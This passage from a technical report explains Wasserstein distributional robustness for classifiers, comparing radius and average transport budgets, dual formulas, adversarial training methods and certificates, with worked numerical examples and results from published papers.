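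The closed expansion avoids the measurability problem, because the set of points at distance at most ε from S is always closed. But it sometimes includes points from which an attacker cannot reach S by moving at most ε. If S is the open interval from 0 to 1, for example, the closed expansion includes −ε, although every point of S is more than ε away from it. Pydi and Jog prove that in Euclidean space these extra points have zero total volume. Intuitively, each of them is at distance exactly ε from S, so a small step towards S leads to a ball of points from which the attacker can reach S. Data with densities therefore put no mass on the extra points, but a finite data set may.

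One of their conditions is too weak. They state that the set-expansion and coupling definitions also agree in Euclidean space when S is merely Lebesgue measurable, whatever the data distribution. Lebesgue measurable sets include every subset of a set with zero volume. Suppose N is a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that has no well-defined length, and S consists of the points (t, 0) in the plane with t in N. This S has zero area, so it is Lebesgue measurable. Suppose also that class 1 is spread evenly along the segment from (0, ε) to (1, ε). The input at (t, ε) is within ε of S only if t belongs to N, so the share of vulnerable inputs is undefined. The statement does hold for data with densities, and it holds for any data distribution if S is a Borel set.

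### The radius as a limit of smooth costs

For large p, the cost (d/ε)^p is close to the radius cost. As p grows, it tends to 0 at any distance d below ε and to ∞ at any distance above ε. At d = ε it equals 1 for every p, whereas the radius cost is 0.

In the four-point example with ε = 0.6 and transport cost (d/ε)^p, the attacker's best plan is either to move the points at 0 and 1 to their midpoint or to move nothing. Moving them raises the lowest possible risk by 1/4 and costs 2 × 1/4 × (0.5/0.6)^p. The value of the game is the increase in risk minus this cost, or 0 if the cost is greater.

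| p | Value of the game |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.009 |
| 10 | 0.169 |
| 20 | 0.237 |
| radius cost | 0.25 |

At ε = 0.5, the values don't converge to the value under the radius cost. Both points must now move by exactly ε to meet, so the transport cost is 1/2 for every p, which exceeds the gain of 1/4. The value is therefore 0 for every p ≥ 1, but it is 1/4 under the radius cost. Dividing the cost by p fixes this, because as p → ∞, (1/p)(d/ε)^p tends to 0 when d = ε and still tends to ∞ when d > ε.

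The smooth costs, with finite p, also avoid the measurability problem, which comes from the hard radius. García Trillos and colleagues observe that when the cost is a multiple of d^p, the attacker's best result from a starting point x varies continuously with x, even if the classifier is discontinuous. Subtracting (d/ε)^p from the attacker's gain still differs from capping W_p at ε, which limits only the average of d^p.

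### Other ideas of a small change

The radius cost depends on the distance d, which can be chosen in many ways for images. The ℓ_∞ norm measures the largest change to any pixel, and the ℓ_2 norm measures Euclidean distance. A radius in one norm is a poor guide to a radius in the other. An MNIST digit has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so changing every pixel by 0.3 moves the image 0.3 in ℓ_∞ and 0.3 × 28 = 8.4 in ℓ_2. An attacker with an ℓ_2 radius of 8.4 could instead change a few dozen pixels completely and leave the rest alone.

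Some attacks don't fit any norm. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees changes many pixels a great deal, yet people hardly notice. For such cases we can list the permitted replacements of each input x in a neighbourhood N(x) and set

c(x, x′) = 0 if x′ is in N(x), and ∞ otherwise

The neighbourhoods needn't be symmetric. Someone disguising malware might be able to add code to a program but not remove any, so x′ can be in N(x) without x being in N(x′). Distances are symmetric, so none can describe these neighbourhoods and W_∞ no longer applies, but the rest of the argument still holds. The attacker can reach ν if some coupling moves the mass at each x only into N(x), and the risk is the average over x of the worst loss in N(x). The results of García Trillos and colleagues require that each x belong to N(x), that the set of permitted pairs (x, x′) be closed, and that their compactness condition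 hold.

### Moving brightness inside an image

Optimal transport can also define the distance between two images. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (Wong, Schmidt and Kolter, 2019) treats an image as a distribution of brightness over its pixels, scaled to total 1. The distance between two images is the lowest cost of rearranging one image's brightness to match the other's, where moving brightness further costs more.

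A row of six pixels shows how this differs from a norm. Let the three on the left have brightness 1/3 each and the others 0. Shifting the pattern one pixel to the right moves all the brightness by one pixel, so the transport distance is 1, while the largest change to any pixel is 1/3. Spreading the brightness evenly over all six pixels changes each of them by only 1/6, but half of the brightness moves three pixels, so the transport distance is 1.5. The shift is therefore a smaller change than the even spread in transport distance, but a larger one in ℓ_∞. *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* (2020) reports that, for common real-world image changes, the transport distance grows roughly in proportion to the size of the change, while the ℓ_2 distance does not.

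This transport takes place within a single image and doesn't involve the data distribution. In this report's model, the pixel-mass distance serves as d in the radius cost, so the limit ε applies to each image separately. The limit on the data distribution is then again a limit on W_∞, with one transport problem nested inside another. Wong and colleagues contrast their approach with a 2018 paper by Sinha and colleagues, in which the attacker perturbs the data distribution. Both approaches are called Wasserstein robustness, but their radii measure different things and can't be compared.

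Wong and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. At a radius of 0.1, which allows the attacker to move a tenth of an image's brightness by one pixel, the accuracy of a standard classifier fell from 94.7% to 3%. The accuracy of a classifier with certified training against ℓ_∞ attacks fell only from 66% to 61%. Training the standard classifier against the new attack raised its accuracy under attack to 76% but lowered its accuracy on untouched images to 80.7%.

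The 76% may overstate the classifier's robustness. The attack repeatedly takes a step that raises the loss and then projects the result back onto the set of permitted images. An exact projection is too slow to repeat at every step, so Wong and colleagues use an approximate one. *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* (2020) measured the projected images with an exact solver and found that they were always much closer to the original than the radius allowed. The attack left much of its budget unused, so a stronger one could have lowered the accuracy further. Certificates, which prove robustness against every attack within the radius, would resolve the doubt, but Wong and colleagues found that existing methods gave no useful bounds for this distance.

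## Average budgets, prices and Wasserstein robust optimisation

An average budget ρ replaces the radius with a cap on W_p(μ, ν) for some finite p, so the attacker can spend on one input what it saves on another. The risk of a classifier f under this budget is

R_p(f, ρ) = sup over ν with W_p(μ, ν) ≤ ρ of E_ν[loss(f(x), y)]

where E_ν is the average over labelled examples (x, y) drawn from ν. Choosing f to make this risk as small as possible is Wasserstein distributionally robust optimisation, or Wasserstein DRO. Label changes still have infinite cost. The condition W_p ≤ ρ means that the average of the p-th power of the distance moved may not exceed ρ^p.

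A common alternative to transport cost for measuring how close two distributions are is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities they give to the same value and ignores how far apart different values are. Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, illustrate the problem with the brightness histogram of a photograph taken by a device that loses some contrast. By Kullback-Leibler divergence, the histogram of the true scene is further from the observed one (5.05) than that of a picture too dark to make out (2.33). W_1 gives the sensible order, with a distance of 30.7 for the true scene and 84.0 for the dark picture. The divergence is even less useful for attacks on classifiers, because an altered photograph is normally an input that does not occur in the data, and the divergence is infinite whenever ν puts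 mass where μ has none.

### Ten points and four budgets

Suppose a classifier correctly labels ten equally weighted points at distances 0.1, 0.2, …, 1.0 from its decision boundary. A point that reaches the boundary counts as an error. With a radius of 0.1, the attacker can move each point by at most 0.1, so only the nearest point reaches the boundary and the worst-case error is 0.10.

The attacker now has an average budget of 0.1 in W_1. Each point has weight 0.1, so moving a point at distance D to the boundary uses 0.1 × D of the budget. The attacker causes the most errors by moving the nearest points first. The first four use 0.01 + 0.02 + 0.03 + 0.04 = 0.10, the whole budget, so the worst error is 0.40.

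In W_2 the cap applies to the average squared distance, which may not exceed 0.1² = 0.01. Moving the two nearest points uses 0.001 and 0.004. Moving the third would use 0.009, but only 0.005 is left, so the attacker moves 5/9 of its mass. The worst error is about 0.256. The same calculation works for any p.

| Limit of 0.1 on | Worst error |
|---|---|
| W_1 | 0.400 |
| W_2 | 0.256 |
| W_4 | 0.156 |
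| W_∞ (radius) | 0.100 |

The same value of ρ therefore allows very different attacks. The ordering in the table holds in general because W_p never exceeds W_∞. Every attack that stays within a radius of ρ also satisfies an average budget of ρ, so the risk for finite p is at least the risk for the radius. A guarantee against the average budget also holds for the radius, but a bad result under the average budget doesn't show that the classifier is weak against the radius.

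The two kinds of limit can rank classifiers differently. Suppose a second classifier has two of its ten points at distance 0.1 and the other eight at distance 1. Under a radius of 0.1, its worst error is 0.20, twice that of the first classifier. Under a W_1 budget of 0.1, moving the two near points uses 0.02, and the remaining 0.08 is enough to move 0.08 of the mass a distance of 1. Its worst error is then 0.28, lower than the first classifier's 0.40.

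Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, credit Ho-Nguyen and Wright with recognising this allocation as a fractional knapsack problem, which means filling a bag of limited capacity with the items that give the most value per unit of weight, cutting the last item if necessary. Gao and Kleywegt prove a matching result for general losses. If the data consist of N equally weighted points and a worst distribution exists, then at least one such distribution splits the mass of at most one point, as happened to the third point under W_2. Allocating the budget is easy once the distances to the nearest error are known, but finding those distances can be hard for a nonlinear classifier.

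### The dual formula

For other losses, a search over all distributions ν looks hopeless. Duality replaces it with a search over a single number γ:

R_p(f, ρ) = inf over γ ≥ 0 of { γρ^p + E_μ[ sup over x′ of { loss(f(x′), y) − γ d(x, x′)^p } ] }

Here γ is a price, the penalty per unit of d^p. For each example (x, y) in the original data, the attacker inside the supremum looks for the replacement x′ with the highest loss after subtracting the penalty for the move. E_μ averages the result over the data. The term γρ^p is the price multiplied by the whole budget, ρ^p.

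The label inside the supremum stays y because changing it has infinite transport cost. For any positive γ, subtracting γ times this cost makes the attacker's net gain minus infinity.

One half of the formula, that every price γ gives an upper bound on the attacked risk, has a short proof. Let φ(x, y) be the supremum at price γ. By definition, the loss at any destination x′ is at most φ(x, y) + γ d(x, x′)^p. Averaging over any coupling that respects the budget shows that the attacked risk is at most E_μ[φ] + γρ^p.

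The other half, that the best price closes the gap, needs conditions. *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport* (Blanchet and Murthy, 2016) proves it on any complete separable metric space. The loss must have a finite average under μ and be upper semicontinuous, meaning its value at a point is never below the limit of values nearby. The 0-1 loss is upper semicontinuous if points on the boundary count as errors. The cost must be lower semicontinuous, the mirror-image condition, and zero only when nothing moves. Gao and Kleywegt independently published a similar theorem within days, for costs of the form d^p with p ≥ 1.

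Strictly speaking, neither theorem covers fixed labels, because both assume finite costs. Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, state a version that allows infinite costs and requires only that the loss be measurable and bounded below. They take the infimum over γ > 0, which avoids having to define zero times infinity.

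The ten points provide a check. For the 0-1 loss, the attacker either moves a point at distance D to the boundary, for a net gain of 1 − γD^p, or leaves it alone and gains nothing. With p = 1, ρ = 0.1 and γ = 2.5, the points at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 contribute 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, and the others contribute zero. The formula gives

2.5 × 0.1 + 0.1 × (0.75 + 0.5 + 0.25) = 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.40

which agrees with the direct calculation. Since every price gives an upper bound and the attack on four points achieves 0.40, both must be optimal.

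The supremum over x′ still has to be computed, and how hard that is depends on the loss. *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* (Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro, 2026) cites a theorem from the survey by Kuhn and colleagues that turns the attacker's problem into a finite convex program if the loss is a maximum of finitely many concave functions of the input. Many losses for linear classifiers have this form, but the loss of a neural network generally doesn't.

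### When a cap matches a price

The average E_μ[φ] is the payoff of an attacker who has no cap but pays a price γ for each unit of d^p, as in the game R(f, ν) − C(μ, ν) with feature cost c = γd^p. The duality formula therefore links this attacker to the capped one. For a given classifier, the price that matches a cap is the extra risk the attacker could cause per extra unit of budget.

With the ten points and W_1, the first 0.01 of budget adds 0.1 to the error, a rate of 10. The rate falls to 5 for the second point, 3.33 for the third, 2.5 for the fourth and 2 for the fifth. A cap of 0.10 is just enough to move the first four points, so every price between 2 and 2.5 is optimal in the formula. Conversely, the price 2.5 matches every cap from 0.06 to 0.10, because at that price the attacker neither gains nor loses by moving the fourth point. The correspondence between caps and prices is therefore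 not one-to-one, and it changes with the classifier and the data.

Blanchet and Murthy show that, in general, an optimal attack uses the whole budget if the best price is positive. They also show that a best price of zero means the budget is large enough to move all the mass to wherever the loss is highest. For the ten points, that takes a W_1 budget of 0.55.

Another question is whether the two models lead to the same classifier. García Trillos and colleagues state that the game with cost d^p/τ, which amounts to a price of 1/τ, can be rewritten with a cap on W_p. They omit the details and note that the relation between τ and the cap is not explicit. Most of the argument follows from the dual formula. Under a cap, the learner minimises γρ^p + E_μ[φ] over both f and γ. If f* and γ* are the best pair, then f* is also the best classifier against the price γ*, because γ*ρ^p doesn't depend on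 f.

Going from a price to a cap requires convexity. If the learner may use any probabilistic classifier with the 0-1 loss, E_μ[φ] is jointly convex in f and γ. Every positive price at which an optimal classifier exists then has a matching cap, which may be zero. Neural networks don't form a convex set of classifiers, so a network that is optimal at some price may not be optimal under any cap.

Even when the same classifier is optimal in both games, their values differ. In the four-point example, with class A at 0 and 3 and class B at 1 and 10, the hedging classifier keeps the value at 0 when the price is 1. It is also optimal under a W_1 cap of 0.1, but the lowest worst-case error is then 0.1. The attacker can move a mass of 0.1 from each of the points at 0 and 1 to 0.5, where any classifier must lose 0.1. Only the game with a price deducts the transport cost, also 0.1, from this gain. Hedging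 still helps under the cap, because the best classifier that doesn't hedge puts its boundary at 0.5 and has a worst-case error of 0.2.

### Linear classifiers and the dual norm

For linear classifiers the formula has a simple solution. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let the classifier predict the sign of ⟨w, x⟩, where w is a vector of weights. The margin m = y⟨w, x⟩ is positive when the prediction is correct. Training usually minimises a convex loss L(m) that falls as the margin grows, such as the hinge loss max{0, 1 − m} or the log loss log(1 + e^(−m)). When the margin changes, each of these losses changes by at most the same amount.

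Suppose the attacker moves x by a vector δ, and the transport cost is the norm ‖δ‖. The margin falls by at most ‖w‖_* × ‖δ‖, where the dual norm ‖w‖_* is the largest value of ⟨w, δ⟩ over all moves δ of norm 1. If the norm is Euclidean, so is its dual. If the norm is the largest absolute change to any pixel, its dual is the sum of the absolute weights.

Now set p = 1 and look at the supremum in the dual formula. If γ is at least ‖w‖_*, no move raises the loss by more than it costs, so the attacker stays put and the supremum is just L(m). If γ is smaller, the attacker profits from moving ever further in the worst direction, and the supremum is infinite. The best price is therefore γ = ‖w‖_*, and the worst-case loss is

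average of L(m) + ρ‖w‖_*

Statisticians have long used this formula. Their technique, called regularisation, adds a penalty on the size of a model's weights to stop the model from fitting accidents of the training sample. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues prove in *Regularization via Mass Transportation* that fixed labels and a W_1 budget produce exactly this penalty, with ρ as its coefficient.

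Under a radius attack, the attacker lowers every margin by ε‖w‖_*, and the worst-case loss is

average of L(m − ε‖w‖_*)

The dual norm is now inside the loss. This makes no difference for examples on the sloping part of the hinge loss, but an example with a large margin can still have zero loss after the shift. The table shows the average hinge loss for pairs of examples, with ‖w‖_* = 1 and a limit of 0.2.

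| Margins | No attack | Radius | W_1 budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 and 3 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |

In the last row, neither example is near the boundary, yet the W_1 attacker can add almost 0.2 to the average loss by moving a tiny fraction of the data very far. If the attacker takes 0.1% of the data from the example with margin 2 and moves it by 200, the transport cost is 0.001 × 200 = 0.2. The loss on the moved data is 199, which adds 0.199 to the average. Moving a smaller fraction further brings the increase closer to 0.2, but no attack reaches it. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues construct such sequences of attacks for every Lipschitz loss, meaning a loss whose slope is bounded.

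Pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, so no image has a pixel at 200, and the penalty overstates what an attacker could do to real inputs. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues also treat inputs confined to a bounded region. For piecewise linear losses, such as the hinge loss, training is still a convex program, but it no longer includes the simple penalty.

They also compare this attacker with one who must move each training example as a whole, with the average move still capped at ρ. Splitting an example's mass among several points can only help the attacker, so the distributional risk is an upper bound on the risk from whole-example moves. For the hinge loss, the two risks are equal if no linear classifier reaches a margin of at least 1 on every example. The log loss never meets the general condition for equality, because its slope approaches its steepest value only at infinity. When the condition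 fails, they know of no efficient way to compute the risk from whole-example moves, but the distributional risk remains tractable.

The link between robustness and regularisation also depends on the loss that stands in for the 0-1 loss. Doubling w doubles the penalty but leaves every prediction unchanged. Take a single example at x = 1 with label +1 and a W_1 budget of 0.5. The worst-case log loss is about 5.0 with w = 10 and about 0.69 with w = 0.01, yet both classifiers have their boundary at 0 and the attacker can make both wrong on half the mass. Le and colleagues prove that, for a class of losses that includes cross-entropy, the usual loss for neural networks, a classifier with no robust errors can have a higher worst-case loss than one that the attacker can make wrong almost everywhere. They also show that the only losses that always rank classifiers by their robust error are positive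 multiples of the 0-1 loss plus a constant for each label.

The order p must also suit the loss. Blanchet and Murthy point out that the worst case is infinite if the loss grows faster than the transport cost. Squared error, the standard loss for predicting a number instead of a class, therefore needs p ≥ 2. For linear regression with fixed outputs, Stefansson and colleagues show that the attacker gives each example i its own radius t_i, where the average of t_i^p can be at most ρ^p. At p = ∞, every example gets the same radius.

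Under W_2, if two examples have prediction errors of 1 and 3, the attacker's best radii are proportional to those errors. When the dual norm of the weights is 1 and ρ = 0.5, the radii are about 0.22 and 0.67, so the attacker concentrates on the example that the model already fits badly. Under the 0-1 loss, moving an example that is already misclassified gains nothing, so the attacker uses the budget on correctly classified examples near the boundary instead.

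### Logistic regression when labels may be wrong

Logistic regression is the linear classifier trained with the log loss. In their 2015 paper, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues solve its robust version for a finite label-flip price κ. The learner chooses the weights w and a price γ ≥ ‖w‖_* to minimise

γρ + average of L(m) + average of max{0, m − κγ}

The last term comes from flipped labels. Flipping the label of an example with margin m raises its log loss by m and costs κγ at the price γ. The attacker flips the label whenever the margin exceeds this cost, so the learner is penalised for being very confident, even about examples it classifies correctly. As κ grows, the last term vanishes, γ falls to ‖w‖_*, and the problem becomes ordinary regularised logistic regression.

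Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues compared κ = 1 with κ = ∞ and with no regularisation on three medical and radar data sets and three pairs of MNIST digits. They averaged over 100 trials, training each time on a random 60% of the data or, for MNIST, on 1,000 random images. The table gives the percentage of test examples classified correctly.

| Data | No regularisation | κ = ∞ | κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
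| Ionosphere | 84.8 | 86.1 | 87.0 |
| Thoracic Surgery | 82.7 | 83.1 | 83.8 |
| Breast Cancer | 94.4 | 95.5 | 95.8 |
| MNIST 1 or 7 | 97.8 | 98.0 | 98.6 |
| MNIST 4 or 9 | 93.7 | 94.6 | 95.1 |
| MNIST 5 or 6 | 94.9 | 95.7 | 96.7 |

The finite price did better every time, by 0.3 to 1.0 percentage points. On the three non-image data sets, this difference was smaller than the standard deviation between trials, which was 2.6 points or more on Ionosphere. The gain was larger on the worst-predicted examples, where the average log loss was 4% to 43% lower with κ = 1 than with κ = ∞. One would expect this from a term that discourages overconfidence, whether or not the training labels contain many mistakes.

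No attacker altered the test data here, so the results concern overfitting and don't show that a finite κ makes a classifier harder to fool. The budgets were also small. In a simulation with ten features and 100 training examples, a budget of 0.1 or more drove the weights practically to zero, so the classifier gave both classes a probability of about 1/2.

The 2015 paper also shows that, for a trained linear classifier, the highest and lowest error (expected 0-1 loss) over the Wasserstein ball are the solutions of two linear programs, which took about 0.05 seconds with 1,000 examples. On Ionosphere, with a budget of about 0.05, the bounds were 0 and 0.19, a range that contained the true error with 95% confidence.

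### Which budget fits a real attacker

A radius suits an attacker whose inputs are inspected one at a time. A driver will notice a stop sign covered in paint, no matter how many other signs the attacker has left alone. Most attacks on images are of this kind, since the attacker keeps each change small to get that one image past a person.

An average budget also fits poorly with fixed labels, because the attacker may move a few inputs far enough to change their true class. The budget limits only how often this can happen. Since the average of d^p is at most ρ^p, at most a share (ρ/t)^p of the mass can move further than t. For ρ = 0.1 and t = 0.4, that is 25% under W_1, 6% under W_2 and 0.4% under W_4. If p must be finite, a larger p is better because it allows fewer of these long moves.

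But some attackers do have a total effort to divide among inputs. A group that rewrites spam by hand has a certain number of working hours, and it can spend them on the messages that are easiest to get past the filter. This assumes that the group knows how close each message is to passing, but it doesn't need to see all the messages in advance, because Blanchet and Murthy's analysis shows that the best attack moves every input within a cut-off distance of an error and leaves the rest. In the ten-point example, the cut-off was 0.4 for W_1.

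A price is the better description if the attacker earns a fixed amount from each success and can always buy more effort. Against a classifier that gives each input a single label, such an attacker moves an input when γd^p is below 1, so the cut-off distance is γ^(−1/p) for any data. The resulting error is the same as for an attacker limited to that radius, except for points exactly at the cut-off.

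These attackers react differently to a better classifier. Suppose the defender doubles all ten distances, to 0.2, 0.4, …, 2.0. The radius attacker with a limit of 0.1 now causes no errors. The attacker who has a price of 2.5 per unit of distance still stops at the cut-off of 0.4, so the error falls from 0.4 to 0.2 (counting the point at the cut-off in both cases). The attacker with a W_1 budget of 0.1 still uses all of it and causes an error of about 0.27.

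A finite-p budget is easiest to justify when there is no attacker and the concern is that the sample misrepresents the population. The logistic-regression work addressed that concern, and there the right budget shrinks as the sample grows. In another simulation by Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues, the budget needed for 95% confidence was about 0.2 with 10 training examples, 0.02 with 100 and 0.003 with 1,000. An attacker's capabilities don't decline when the defender collects more data, so Birrell and Shen keep the budget fixed when they study adversarial training.

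They also analyse costs that combine a radius with a budget. Moves up to a distance δ cost nothing, and longer moves have a cost that depends on the excess distance. For the original ten points, suppose δ = 0.1 and the average excess distance is at most 0.01. The nearest point can cross the boundary at no cost, moving the second across uses the whole budget, and the worst error is 0.20. Such a cost suits an attacker who can make small changes unnoticed but runs a growing risk with larger ones.

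## Training classifiers against a transport adversary

Training against a transport adversary is the game with a neural network as the learner. The dual formula splits the attacker's problem into a separate search for each example, but it also requires finding the best transport penalty γ, which changes whenever the network's weights change. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) avoids this problem by fixing γ in advance.

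### Training at a fixed price

With the price fixed, the learner minimises the average over the data of

φ(x, y) = sup over x′ of { loss(f(x′), y) − γ d(x, x′)² }

where d is Euclidean distance and the label stays fixed. Each round of training begins with one example (x, y). From x, the algorithm takes 15 steps of gradient ascent on the loss minus γd², which leads to an altered input x̂. It then changes the weights by one ordinary gradient step that lowers the loss on (x̂, y).

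The second step treats x̂ as fixed, although the best x̂ depends on the weights. This is valid because x̂ maximizes the loss minus γd², so a slight shift in x̂ barely changes that quantity. The gradient of φ with respect to the weights is therefore the gradient of the loss at x̂.

A classifier on a line has its boundary at 0 and a log loss of log(1 + e^(−4x)) on examples with label +1. With a transport penalty of 4, the adversary moves three such examples as follows.

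| Original point | Moves to | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.313 | 0.693 |
| 0.5 | 0.422 | 0.127 | 0.170 |
| 1 | 0.991 | 0.018 | 0.019 |

The attacker uses almost all of its budget on the example nearest the boundary. The W_2 distance between the original and the moved points is about 0.15. The transport penalty and the classifier determine this distance, so a user who wants a particular budget must find the matching penalty by trial and error.

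### Why the price must be high

Gradient ascent finds the worst input only if it can't get stuck on a lower peak. Sinha and colleagues guarantee this for smooth losses. Suppose that moving the input by a distance t changes the gradient of the loss by at most Lt. The loss can then curve upwards at a rate of at most L, while the penalty γd² curves at a rate of 2γ. If 2γ exceeds L, the difference curves downwards everywhere, so it is concave and has a single peak. (Sinha and colleagues state the condition as γ ≥ L, for costs at least as curved as half the squared distance.)

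In the example L is 4, so the search will find the highest peak at any penalty weight above 2. At a weight of 1 it can fail. Starting from 0.9, ascent stops at 0.83, where the loss minus the penalty is 0.03, and misses a higher peak of 0.41 at −1.07, on the other side of the boundary.

Many networks use the ReLU activation, max(0, t), whose kink at zero can make the gradient of the loss jump. No finite L then exists, and Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the worst input for such networks is NP-hard. They recommend smooth activations such as ELU, a rounded version of ReLU. With a smooth loss and a large enough transport penalty, their algorithm approaches a stationary point of the training problem, where the gradient is zero, at the same rate as ordinary training, apart from a fixed error due to inexact ascent. The algorithm took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the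 same as other adversarial methods.

A high transport penalty also weakens the attacker, so the guarantee covers only small to moderate attacks. The method is a heuristic against stronger ones.

### What the certificate covers

Because every price gives an upper bound on the attacked risk, the trained network comes with a certificate. Its average loss on the data, under any attack with W_2 ≤ ρ, is at most

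average of φ + γρ²

The average of φ over the three points is 0.20. At the distance the attack covered, the bound is 0.29, exactly the average loss after the attack. The bound still holds at other budgets but may be loose. With no attack, for example, the bound is 0.20 and the loss is 0.15.

The certificate bounds the average log loss. When a classifier answers wrongly, it gives the true label a probability of at most 1/2, so the log loss is at least log 2, or about 0.69. Dividing the certificate by 0.69 therefore gives an upper bound on the error rate. In the example this bound is 42%, while the true worst-case error rate at that budget is 34%. Because the certificate bounds an average, it doesn't show which inputs are safe.

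The certificate covers a radius attacker with the same limit, but it depends on finding the true supremum. If ascent stops at a lower peak, the computed φ is too small and the certificate may be false.

To cover the population from which the sample was drawn, Sinha and colleagues add an error term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of examples, and grows with the complexity of the network. They concede that the resulting bound may be too large for security-critical use, and they omit the error term when they plot their certificates. One can instead apply the formula to test examples, which requires no error term but proves nothing about other inputs.

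Their experiments are now mainly of historical interest. On MNIST, they trained a small ELU network against their attacker and compared it with networks trained ordinarily and with three kinds of adversarial training whose Euclidean radius matched the distance their attacker had covered. Every network classified at least 99% of the unperturbed test digits correctly. Under 15-step projected gradient attacks, which climb the loss and return to the permitted ball after each step, their network made the fewest errors at small perturbations but did worse than the others at large ones. The concavity condition held for 98% of the training images, so even here the certificate had a small gap. The experiments predate AutoAttack, a combination of several attacks released in 2020 that has become the usual test of robustness within a fixed radius.

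### Standard adversarial training as a special case

Replacing the squared distance with the radius cost turns the same recipe into standard adversarial training, because φ then becomes the worst loss within the radius. Madry and colleagues published this training method in 2018, using gradient ascent with a projection back into the ball to search for the worst loss.

Bui and colleagues used this in 2022 to bring several training methods into one framework. One of them, TRADES, needs an extra step, because its objective compares the network's answers on the original and the altered input:

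loss(f(x), y) + β × loss(f(x), f(x′))

The first term rewards accuracy on untouched data, the second penalizes answers that change under attack, and β sets the balance between them. Computing the second term requires a coupling, which records where each altered input came from, because the attacked distribution ν doesn't include that information. *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (Bai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) restates the framework as a worst case over couplings. With p = ∞, this version gives TRADES exactly.

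Bui and colleagues also soften the edge of the ball, using the kind of cost described earlier that applies only to distance beyond the radius. Birrell and Shen show that if the loss changes by at most M per unit of distance and the cost is the square of the excess distance, φ exceeds the worst loss within the radius by at most M²/(4γ). In the log-loss example M is 4, so the bound is 1 when γ is 4 and 0.01 when γ is 400. Raising γ therefore gradually brings the method back to standard training. According to Birrell and Shen, Bui and colleagues found in experiments that the softened cost made networks more robust.

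### Attacks and bounds for a given average budget

A fixed price leaves the budget to chance. Bai and colleagues start from the budget and ask how fast the worst loss rises as the budget grows from zero. For a finite p above 1, their answer is

worst loss ≈ ordinary loss + ρΥ, with Υ = (average of ‖g‖_*^q)^(1/q) and 1/p + 1/q = 1

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and ‖g‖_* is its dual norm. For p = 2, q is also 2, so Υ is the root mean square of the gradient norms.

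The calculation also gives the attack. Under W_2, each image moves a distance of ρ‖g‖_*/Υ in the direction that raises its loss fastest. If four images have gradient norms of 1, 1, 1 and 3, then Υ is 1.73. With ρ = 8/255, a common limit for images, the first three move by 4.6/255 and the fourth by 13.9/255. This raises the average loss by about 1.73ρ, compared with 1.5ρ from moving every image by ρ. At p = ∞, every image moves equally far, and if distance is measured by the largest pixel change, the attack is the fast gradient sign method. Bai and colleagues repeat the step up to 50 times, rescaling the moves whenever they exceed the budget.

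Bai and colleagues' first attempts failed because they used cross-entropy loss, whose gradient is large on images that the network already gets wrong, so the attacker wastes budget on them. Suppose a linear classifier with unit weights has margins of −1 and 0.3 on two examples, so that it already misclassifies the first. A single step proportional to the gradient of the log loss moves the first example 1.7 times as far as the second. Making the second one wrong this way takes a W_2 budget of 0.42, although 0.21 is enough if the first does not move. Bai and colleagues therefore use a loss, ReDLR, that is constant on misclassified images. On correctly classified images, it depends on the true class's score minus the runner-up's, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores.

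They tested the attack on networks from RobustBench, a public collection of robust image classifiers. The table gives average accuracy on CIFAR-10, with a limit of either 8/255 on the largest pixel change or 1/2 on the Euclidean distance.

| Attack | Pixel limit | Euclidean limit |
|---|---|---|
| Radius, AutoAttack | 57.66% | 75.78% |
| W_2, cross-entropy | 61.32% | 74.62% |
| W_2, DLR (not flat on errors) | 79.00% | 78.69% |
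| W_2, ReDLR | 45.46% | 61.69% |

A W_2 attacker can copy any radius attack, so the true accuracy under W_2 can't exceed the accuracy under AutoAttack. Three of the four results with the other two losses do exceed it, so those attacks didn't lower accuracy as far as a W_2 attacker could.

The two threats also rank networks differently. Two networks from 2021, one by Rebuffi and colleagues and one by Gowal and colleagues, have similar accuracy under a radius of 8/255 (66.6% and 66.1%), but under W_2 they fall to 48.0% and 59.3%. Accuracy under a radius is therefore a poor predictor of accuracy against an attacker who can concentrate effort.

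Bai and colleagues also use the first-order formula to estimate a lower limit on accuracy under attack without running a full attack. Suppose a network classifies 90% of images correctly, with an average loss of 0.2 on those and 2.2 on the rest, for an overall loss of 0.4. When an image becomes misclassified, its loss rises by about 2. If the attack raises the overall loss to 0.6, it can have flipped at most about 10% of the images, so accuracy is still at least about 80%. For 100 images and one common architecture, the calculation took 0.55 seconds, and AutoAttack took 401.

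Bai and colleagues call these limits certified, but the limits hold only as the budget tends to zero. The straight-line formula can underestimate the worst loss, predicting 0.26 instead of the true 0.29 for the three points on a line with a W_2 budget of 0.15. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that at a radius of 8/255, some networks had a "lower bound" above the accuracy that AutoAttack measured. At this widely used radius, the limits are quick estimates rather than guarantees.

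### When the surrogate loss misstates the worst error

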